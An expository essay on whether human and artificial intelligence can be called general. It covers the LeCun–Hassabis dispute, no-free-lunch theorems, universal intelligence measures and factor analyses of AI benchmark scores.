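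The remaining disagreement is over whether people also needed smaller, more specialised changes. Vocal learning was probably one. Songbirds can copy new sounds despite their tiny brains, while chimpanzees hardly can despite having far larger ones, so the ability doesn't simply come with general capacity. Chimpanzees can't learn to speak, but they can make signs with their hands. One called Washoe learned the meaning of more than 300. Another, Nim Chimpsky, once made an utterance of sixteen signs, his longest on record, but it used only five different signs, repeated in no clear order. Apes must therefore lack something besides control of the voice. It could be general capacity or a special gift for grammar.

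A desire to share information may have been another specialised change. At twelve months, human infants point out things that are useful to someone else, and Laland and Seed report that other apes don't. Infants that young can handle only very simple relations, so greater capacity probably doesn't explain the difference. Leavens and colleagues would ask whether the apes had grown up with people who pointed things out to them. If the difference persists in apes raised that way, the human change included a new motive as well as a larger capacity.

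## Can any finite mind be general?

Some AI researchers think human intelligence is too limited to be called general. Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued about this in public in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people's belief in their own generality is "simply an illusion". Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

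Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of thing it learns from. But he argued that a brain could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data.

### The argument from chess

LeCun's main example was chess, at which he said people "suck". A chess program searches a huge tree of possible moves and replies, and people don't have enough memory to do the same. He and three co-authors develop the example in a later paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards. Computers play far better, and a program that beats him isn't particularly difficult to write.

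Goldfeder and his co-authors use the example against two common reasons for calling people general. One is that an educated adult can do many kinds of task, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can specialise in anything, from medicine to plumbing. They consider both reasons circular, because people chose the tasks by looking at what people do. In their view, humans are superb at adapting, but only within the range of tasks that mattered in human evolution.

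Yet Carlsen's ancestors did not need chess to survive, so his skill is evidence that people can learn well outside the range of tasks their ancestors faced, even if they never reach the highest possible standard. Hassabis similarly said it was amazing that people with brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747. If a program that beats Carlsen is easy to write, that is also evidence of human generality, because people write it.

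The charge of circularity is harder to answer, because a list of tasks drawn up by humans will leave out tasks humans have never thought of trying. The obvious way to avoid that bias is to consider every possible task, and mathematicians have worked out the consequences of doing so.

### No free lunch

Suppose mushrooms can be red or brown, spotted or plain, and tall or short. That makes eight kinds, and someone knows from experience whether each of four kinds is poisonous. The table shows two rules that fit everything this person knows. One is that red mushrooms are poisonous, and the other is that a mushroom is poisonous if it is both spotted and tall, or neither.

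| Mushroom | Experience | "Red" rule | "Both or neither" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, spotted, tall | Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous |
| Red, plain, short | Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous |
| Brown, spotted, short | Edible | Edible | Edible |
| Brown, plain, tall | Edible | Edible | Edible |
| Red, spotted, short | Unknown | Poisonous | Edible |
| Red, plain, tall | Unknown | Poisonous | Edible |
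| Brown, spotted, tall | Unknown | Edible | Poisonous |
| Brown, plain, short | Unknown | Edible | Poisonous |

The two rules give opposite answers for every mushroom the person hasn't tried. The four unknown kinds could turn out in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways. Someone who trusts the "red" rule gets all four right in one case, three right in four cases, two right in six, one right in four and none right in one. The average is two out of four, or 50%. Someone who trusts the other rule also averages 50%, and so does someone who tosses a coin.

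The computer scientist David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all possible yes/no problems of any given size, every learner gets 50% of the cases it hasn't seen right. Researchers call this and related results "no free lunch" theorems, because a learner that does better than chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others.

The number of possible problems grows very quickly. With n yes/no features there are 2^n kinds of thing, and a rule can answer yes or no for each kind, so there are 2^(2^n) possible rules. Three features give 256 rules. Ten give 2^1,024, a number with 309 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has only about 80. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

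The size of that number is a little misleading. Any single rule for ten features is a list of 1,024 answers, which fits in 128 bytes of computer memory or a few pages of a notebook. A patient person could memorize any one of the rules if a teacher gave all the answers. With a hundred features, the list would have about 10^30 entries, too many for any person or computer to store. So a finite mind cannot learn most possible rules, but this is equally true of every animal and machine, and is no reason to think that humans are especially narrow.

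### Why learning works anyway

The 50% average counts every possible rule as equally likely. In a world like that, experience would be useless, because someone who had tried some mushrooms could infer nothing about the rest. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that problems in the real world, by contrast, share a great deal of structure.

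Goldblum's team measures structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, since a short program can print them in a loop. Almost no possible data can be compressed this way. Of all the strings of a given length, at most about one in 500 has a program even ten bits shorter than the string itself. If real data were drawn at random from all possible strings, we could hardly ever compress them. But the team found that they could compress real data sets substantially, including the correct answers that a learner has to predict.

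A learner that prefers simple rules could therefore do well on many unrelated problems, and the team found this preference in several kinds of neural network. In one experiment, they gave networks designed to recognise images tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks. They turned each column into a pixel, which produced pictures with no visual meaning. The networks still learned to predict the answers well, and their preference for simple solutions explained almost all of this success.

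Another experiment used number sequences produced by short arithmetic formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 as i counts up from 0. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas, and this preference for simplicity was stronger in its larger versions. Even untrained language models with random settings produced simple repeating patterns far more often than chance would, so the preference must come partly from how such networks are built. Cantlon and Piantadosi gave the learner in their model of human pattern-finding the same preference.

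These results undermine a popular argument for specialised minds, that each kind of problem needs its own method because no one method can learn everything. Goldblum and colleagues also calculate the risk of letting a machine choose the method. If it tries 100 million candidate models on 20,000 test examples and keeps the best, there is a more than 99% probability that the chosen model's true accuracy is within 3.4 percentage points of its score on those examples. This is because the risk of picking a model that scored well by luck grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A set of specialists with a good way of choosing among them is then a general learner too, so the theorem favours neither the single-capacity view nor the package view.

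However, the data sets that researchers test are probably more orderly than the world as a whole, because people tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern, as with airline delays. This bias matters little if we want to know how widely a learner can be useful to people, but it matters more if we want to escape the human point of view, as Goldfeder and colleagues do.

They also make an argument that doesn't depend on Wolpert's average. A system with a fixed supply of energy has less for each task as the number of tasks grows, and each task's share approaches zero as that number approaches infinity. A specialist should therefore do better at its task than a generalist. They give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They would not expect an AI that also folds laundry to predict those shapes as well.

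This argument assumes that the tasks have little in common. A student who splits 100 hours evenly among ten subjects has only ten hours for each, but the hours spent on algebra also help with physics and economics. Goldfeder's team accepts that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete for the same parts of a network. The size of the specialist's advantage therefore depends on the tasks and cannot be derived from a theorem alone.

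### A score for every possible task

Universal intelligence, the measure that Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing with general intelligence, builds a preference for simplicity into its definition. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter begin with an ordinary definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn it into a formula:

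Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program.
- μ is one environment, such as a game or a maze. It receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
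- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, in bits.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Full marks in the simpler environment therefore add about a thousand times as much to the score.

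Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. A person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test will say 10. Yet the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 as its first four terms, and its fifth is 58. We regard 10 as the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

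The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. Chess takes many bits to describe, so the measure gives it little weight, and Deep Blue fails at everything else. A crude program that only remembers which actions brought rewards would score higher, because it can learn a little in a huge number of simple environments. Legg and Hutter are unsure how people would score. They expect humans to do well in very simple environments, but they describe much of the human brain as "quite specialised" for handling information from the senses and suggest that some learning programs might score higher than people.

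Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence score exactly, because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes a practical test hard to build. The ranking of two agents can also change with the programming language used to measure complexity. In a language with a one-word command for the rules of chess, chess would be a simple environment and Deep Blue's score would rise. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple languages to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, but admit they have no elegant solution.

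*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is reasonable for the intelligence-test example, which shows that people value simple answers but not that simple answers are usually true. Goldblum's compression results support the weights better because they concern real data. Even so, the only reason to expect the world to stay simple is that it has been simple so far, and that reasoning is itself an inference from experience.

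### What a person with unlimited paper could do

Hassabis's defence of human generality relies on an idea from the mathematician Alan Turing. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation that any computer can, given the right instructions on its tape. Hassabis described both the human brain and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines.

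A person with a pencil, unlimited paper and unlimited time could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, including the chess programs that beat Carlsen. In this sense, humans can do any computable task. But a modern processor carries out billions of steps per second. A person doing one step per second without sleep would need about 32 years to complete a billion steps, and would die before finishing a game of chess.

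The person also wouldn't have to understand chess or learn anything. Somebody else would have written the instructions, and a home computer from the 1980s with unlimited memory could follow them just as well. That computer would be universal in Turing's sense but not intelligent in any ordinary sense. Legg and Hutter think the definition of intelligence has to include speed of learning, because trying a vast number of possible solutions may eventually solve a hard problem but takes hardly any intelligence.

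Computing power doesn't get around the no-free-lunch result either. Even with unlimited computing power, a learner that has data on four of the eight kinds of mushroom still faces 16 possibilities for the other four, and it has no reason to prefer any of them without some assumption about the world. Hassabis did say that the learner would need enough data. Enough data could cover every case, but a problem with a hundred features has about 10^30 cases.

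Goldfeder's team doubts that brains are even approximately universal, and adds that it wouldn't matter if they were, because people with finite memory, time and attention can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". This describes people's actual abilities better than universality does, but it also applies to machines. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the networks behind most language models, have a finite context and so aren't strictly universal either.

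The Turing-machine argument does identify one ability that may separate people from other animals. People can follow instructions for a task they have never seen, and can use marks on paper to extend their memory. Nobody has shown that a chimpanzee can work through an arbitrary written procedure. But writing is a human invention, and most people learn procedures that others worked out, so this kind of generality comes partly from human culture.

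### A box of gadgets

Steven Pinker, who thinks human intelligence evolved together with language and cooperation, attacked the idea of general intelligence three years before LeCun did. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published Pinker's essay with a reply on his blog, in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker defines intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment, so he considers a clever basketball strategy stupid for a player who wants to lose, or under different rules. He concludes that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments". He also concludes that AI will bring better and better gadgets but no all-purpose "wonder algorithm", and says that nobody needs the best self-driving car to be a good babysitter.

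The conclusion doesn't follow from the definition. A strategy is clever only relative to a goal, but one learner could find clever strategies for many different goals. The same person can learn to win at basketball and to drive.

Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of general intelligence and offered a thought experiment in which a computer simulates Albert Einstein's brain at a thousand times its normal speed. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, the computer would discover special relativity within hours. After a year, it would have had a thousand years of Einstein's thoughts. Aaronson thinks nearly anyone would call such a machine superintelligent, so the concept makes sense even if nobody ever builds one.

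Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein had offered world government as the only way to save mankind, and a faster Einstein would have reached the same opinion sooner. Pinker also argued that speed does little for science, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories, a thousandfold increase in speed lets a blind search reach theories only about ten bits more complex, since 2^10 is 1,024. Experiments would also take as long as before.

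Aaronson replied that the calculation wrongly assumes a blind search. The simulated Einstein would have the real one's talent for finding shortcuts through the possible theories, as well as the extra speed. This answers the point about blind search but not the one about experiments. It also doesn't show that Einstein's talent would work outside physics, which is the central question in a dispute about *general* intelligence. The thought experiment is a good argument that machines could far surpass people in some fields, but a weak argument that success in all fields comes from a single ability.

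A month later they returned to the subject in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. He argued that we can imagine one body that flies, sees through walls and shoots heat from its eyes, but no single advanced physiology would produce all three. Real machines do these things separately, each with its own technology. Aaronson asked him to picture a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about a device for playing music, writing documents, talking to friends and doing hard sums. The sceptic might ask why anyone would expect one machine to do such different things, yet computers now do all of them.

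The computer supports both of their views. It shows that a general device can exist, but programmers had to write a separate program for each use, much as Pinker would expect. The open question in 2022 was whether one method of learning could produce the programs by itself. Pinker remarked then that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles and legal briefs, except to show that it could. People now use single language models for all of these jobs, so at least in work with text, one trained system does many of the jobs for which he expected separate gadgets.

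### Measuring breadth apart from power

LeCun's chess example and Aaronson's Einstein are both about how well a mind performs, but the dispute is about the range of problems it can solve. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to measure the two separately. It calls an agent fully general if it can solve every problem up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low. By this definition, generality is a matter of degree, and a finite mind can be as general as any other.

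Their method begins with a graph of an agent's success rate at each level of difficulty. The area under the curve is the agent's capability. To find its generality, they multiply each success rate by the difficulty, add up the results across all levels to get a total M, and calculate the spread:

spread = √(2M − capability²)

Generality is 1 divided by the spread. The table gives the generality of three imaginary agents on problems whose difficulty ranges evenly from 0 to 10. The last column rescales generality to run from −1 to 1.

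| Agent | Capability | M | Spread | Adjusted generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5, nothing harder | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Solves half the problems at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Solves only problems harder than 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | −1 |

All three agents solve half the problems, so they would get the same score on an ordinary test. But the first agent reliably solves any problem that is easy enough, while the third can solve hard problems and fails at simple ones.

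Unlike g, this measure doesn't depend on how people differ, so it could be calculated even for the last survivor in Kovacs and Conway's meteor strike thought experiment. Hernández-Orallo's team gave 23 maze puzzles to 496 people and found that no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation in their results, yet some individuals had very high generality. About 13% of participants did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones.

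The team also compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on letter series such as a, d, g, j. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet did very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they missed easy series with other kinds of pattern. In a different test, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general. Capability and generality were only weakly related in most of the comparisons, so a mind can be high in one and low in the other.

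These figures depend heavily on how researchers define difficulty. Multiplying long numbers is easy for computers and hard for people, while walking across a room is the reverse, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. A scale based on what people find difficult would therefore make people look general and computers look erratic. The team tried to avoid this by basing difficulty on properties of the problem itself where possible. For the letter series, it used the length of the shortest program that produces the series, adjusted for how long the program takes to run. But most of the tests contained only one kind of problem, so a high score for mazes shows that someone can solve many kinds of maze, but not that they can do something unrelated, such as learn French.

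Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also argue that limited resources can favour breadth. Suppose an animal has ten units of brainpower, and that easy tasks need one unit each and a hard task needs all ten. If every task is equally common and equally rewarding, the animal does better by learning ten easy tasks than one hard one. Goldfeder's team reaches the opposite conclusion because it has in mind tasks like protein folding, where being the best at one hard thing brings a large reward. Both arguments are sound, and which one applies depends on how the rewards are distributed.

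### Words and facts

LeCun and Hassabis disagree mostly about what "general" means. Both accept that no finite mind can do well at every computable task, and neither denies that people learn a great many things. LeCun is right if the word means universal, since nothing could then qualify, but Hassabis is right if it means able to learn many kinds of task, including new ones.

LeCun himself seems to value that kind of ability most. In 2026 he described real intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. In place of artificial general intelligence, he and Goldfeder's team propose aiming for a system that can learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure its progress by how fast it learns new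 skills. Most people would call such a system generally intelligent.

Pinker's disagreement with Aaronson is also partly about words. By the second round, Pinker agreed that one could define superintelligence and recognise it if one saw it, and argued only that no single real thing corresponds to it. That claim is about how minds and machines work, so evidence can count for or against it.

There is also a factual disagreement about how far human learning reaches. Goldfeder's team says that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Calculus and chess are hard to fit into that range unless it includes anything that uses the same memory and reasoning as some ancestral task, and then the claim rules out very little. To support the claim, the team would have to say in advance which tasks fall outside the range, and then show that people learn those much more slowly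 than equally complex tasks within it.

The most practically important disagreement is over how much different tasks have in common. To test this, researchers could train one system on many tasks and an equally large system on only one of them, with the same total computing for each, and compare the two on the task they share. If the broad system does as well, what it learns from the other tasks must be making up for the time it spends on them. If it falls further behind with each task added, specialized systems will continue to outperform general ones.

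## Do AI systems have a general ability or an uneven set of abilities?

Spearman found a general factor by comparing many people's scores on the same tests. Researchers now apply the same method to AI models, using their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) treats each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test item. The comparison is purely mathematical and does not imply that models think like people.

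### A general factor across models

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half the scores were missing, partly because the newer benchmarks did not exist when the older models came out. Nineteen models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and short computer programs. A single component accounted for 90% of the variance in those models' scores on the five benchmarks, far more than g usually does in people.

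Larger studies find a smaller factor, but it still accounts for most of the variance. Krakauer cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which one factor accounted for about 66% of the variance across 591 models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70% and reports up to three factors larger than chance would produce. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes disagreements about the number of factors to changes in the models studied and to overly narrow benchmark sets.

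The general factor reflects correlations between different kinds of tests as well as similar ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer also analysed four periods separately, using four of the five benchmarks.

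| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the factor was strongest when every lab took the same approach of using larger networks and more data, and that it weakened as labs began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before they answer.

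The fall to 64% is very weak evidence. If four models had completely unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still typically account for about 60% of the variance by chance. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm the change. In a better comparison, with all five benchmarks and seven models from each of the two middle periods, the share fell from 92% to 77%. But the average score also rose, from 59% to 80%. Differences between models shrink as scores approach the maximum, which can lower the correlations even if no lab has specialised.

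Krakauer reports another sign of specialisation. Once he subtracts the general factor, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he infers that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the subtraction alone would produce almost the same average. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so subtracting the factor is much like subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The five remainders then add up to zero, and if they vary equally, their correlations must average −1/4. The scores that still rise together are more informative. Competition mathematics rises with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic rises with programming.

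### Why scores might rise together

Suppose a psychologist tested children aged 3 to 18 as one group. The older children would do better on nearly everything, and the scores would yield a very large general factor that mostly reflected age. Similarly, newer AI models tend to be trained with more computing power and data than older ones, so a general factor could appear even if their abilities had nothing else in common.

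Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line between release dates and scores on each benchmark, then keeping only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. Release date therefore inflates the factor but does not account for most of it. However, two models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and cost, so this correction leaves much of the effect of computing power in place.

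In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) examined the effect of model size directly, using 19 tasks from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the effect of each model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network). One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and Kearns thinks this factor largely reflected size. That may be too strong, since size explained a little under half of the factor's variation. His preferred analysis replaces the single factor with two of similar importance, but these also appear when he leaves size out and only changes how he scales the scores. The number of parameters is also an incomplete measure, because it doesn't reflect how much data a model learned from or how good the data were.

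Even a factor that survived every correction of this kind might not be a single ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. Suppose a company adds more chess games and more medical papers to the training data of each new model. Chess and medicine scores will rise together, even if learning chess does nothing for medicine. Benchmark scores look much the same under either explanation, just as human test scores fit both Spearman's theory and Thomson's.

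Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent explanation in its second component. Models that score high on it are good at multi-step computer work but relatively weak at video and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on coding. If one ability determined performance on everything, that investment should have improved advanced mathematics just as much. But the component was barely larger than random data would produce, and Epoch AI calls the result only a bit of evidence.

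### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark from this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On the paper's scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, has a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1, so the formula gives scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. Hard benchmarks can separate models that score similarly on easy ones. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and an α of 4, GPT-5 would score 50% and GPT-4 only about 1.5%.

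The method can also compare models that have no benchmark in common. If models A and B have scores on one benchmark, and B and C have scores on another, B's scores link A to C. The method finds the model capabilities and benchmark difficulties that best fit all the known scores together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations.

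The public index uses the same method with 41 benchmarks and a different scale. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

The index's formula assumes that ability is one thing, so a rising index does not show that it is. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot capture everything a model can do, and that they chose it for simplicity. The estimated capabilities still explain 85% of the variation in a separate measure, based on how long the tasks that models can complete would take a person (on a logarithmic scale). Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models do better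 than predicted on the image benchmark.

The index is also better at ranking models than at showing how close they are to people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### High scores and strange gaps

AI systems' scores can show a strong general factor even when each system's abilities are uneven, far better than people's on some tasks and far worse on others. Suppose three models score 90, 94 and 98 on physics questions, and 10, 14 and 18 on reading clocks. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, yet all three models are excellent at physics and terrible at reading clocks. As with g, the correlations reflect only differences between the models, not how well they all do on a task.

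In late 2026, mathematics is among AI systems' strongest abilities. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, had come in November. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Outside mathematics, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from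 scratch.

Results on paid work are lower but improving fast. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Anthropic reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2's failures don't show that it is narrower than a person, because each project compares it with a professional in that kind of work, and few freelancers could match the professionals in 41% of trades other than their own.

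The unevenness also appears within a single workplace. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents, working without help, succeeded 79% of the time at research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. People may find the second kind of work harder too, so this gap alone doesn't show that the agents are unlike people.

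Tasks that are easy for people provide a clearer contrast. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of each question, they averaged 86%. Small random errors could explain this drop, since a system that is right 97% of the time has about an 86% chance of being right five times in a row. The types of error are better evidence of uneven abilities, since visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

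Haznitrama and colleagues found the same weakness with tests adapted from psychology. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that cannot contain one. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from pictures alone, but 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. When the task was to find the missing piece of a pattern, people did much better with pictures than with text, while the models did better with text.

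People and models also failed for different reasons. People made most of their errors in the box task because they forgot earlier moves, and their scores rose almost to the maximum when they could see a record of those moves. The models always had the full record but still chose badly when the boxes were shown as pictures. Only two of the ten models had trouble with the same versions of the tests as people did. The human group was small, with 11 people in the box task, and the models date from 2025 or slightly later. Still, the same study found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in ordinary benchmarks, so that factor evidently did not make the models similar to people.

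### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec, after whom the paradox is named, observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that we don't notice how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so we find it difficult even when the problem is fairly simple.

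The paradox still describes vision quite well. The best models can do research-level mathematics, yet most of their errors on *Humanity's First Exam* come from misreading what is in front of them. The paradox probably also describes manual dexterity. In February 2026, Chilson and Schwitzgebel listed dexterity, along with reliably interpreting everyday scenes, among the things that AI struggles to do and people do effortlessly. By November, Anthropic was reporting "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" from its new models. That is evidence that robots controlled by such models are improving, but not that they can use their hands as well as a person.

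Language is harder to fit into Moravec's account. Young children learn to talk without formal lessons, while most adults find advanced mathematics very hard, yet AI systems became good at both within a few years. Machines may instead learn best where people have left plenty of examples. The internet holds an enormous amount of text, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces in their fingers while tying a shoelace. But lack of data can't be the whole explanation, since the internet is also full of pictures. If data are the main obstacle, then, contrary to Moravec's account, enough recordings of skilled movement should let robots learn dexterity about as readily as models learned language.

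Neither account explains why OpenAI's agents are so much better at one kind of computer work than another. Monitoring a training run and writing code both happen on a screen and involve a lot of text, so the gaps in AI ability cannot all come from the difference between thinking and moving.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think we should expect gaps like these from systems built so differently from us. They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence combines abilities far above human level with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the same subject. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and recommends studying it with methods psychologists developed for babies and animals.

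A system that works consistently can still make strange mistakes. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, but an image-labelling program gets it badly wrong. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that such programs respond consistently to features of the image that people can't see. Critics conclude from the errors that the program never understood what it was labelling, but people also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, one absurd error does not show that an AI system is unintelligent. A system may also produce one brilliant result without being able to do anything else.

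Chilson and Schwitzgebel mainly argue against the idea that AI is moving up a single scale, from narrow systems to the human level and then beyond it. Placing a system on such a scale requires choosing which kinds of task count and how much weight each deserves. They argue that any such choice is arbitrary, because equally reasonable weights would give very different results.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by human abilities, and it shows how much an overall score depends on the weight given to each ability. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human test scores and gives each up to 10 points. A total of 100 would count as AGI.

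| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

If the first four abilities, which resemble what schools teach and test, made up 80% of the total instead of 40%, GPT-5 would score 79. If they made up 20%, it would score 46. Depending on the weights, GPT-5 looks either fairly close to a well-educated adult or less than halfway there. But it beats GPT-4 with any weights, because it does at least as well on every row.

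Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is much stronger against a scale that includes people than against one that only ranks AI models. As they say, a single number loses a lot of information when the abilities it combines are weakly correlated. Across AI models the correlations are strong, which is why the Epoch index works, but they are little help in comparing a model with a person, who has different strengths.

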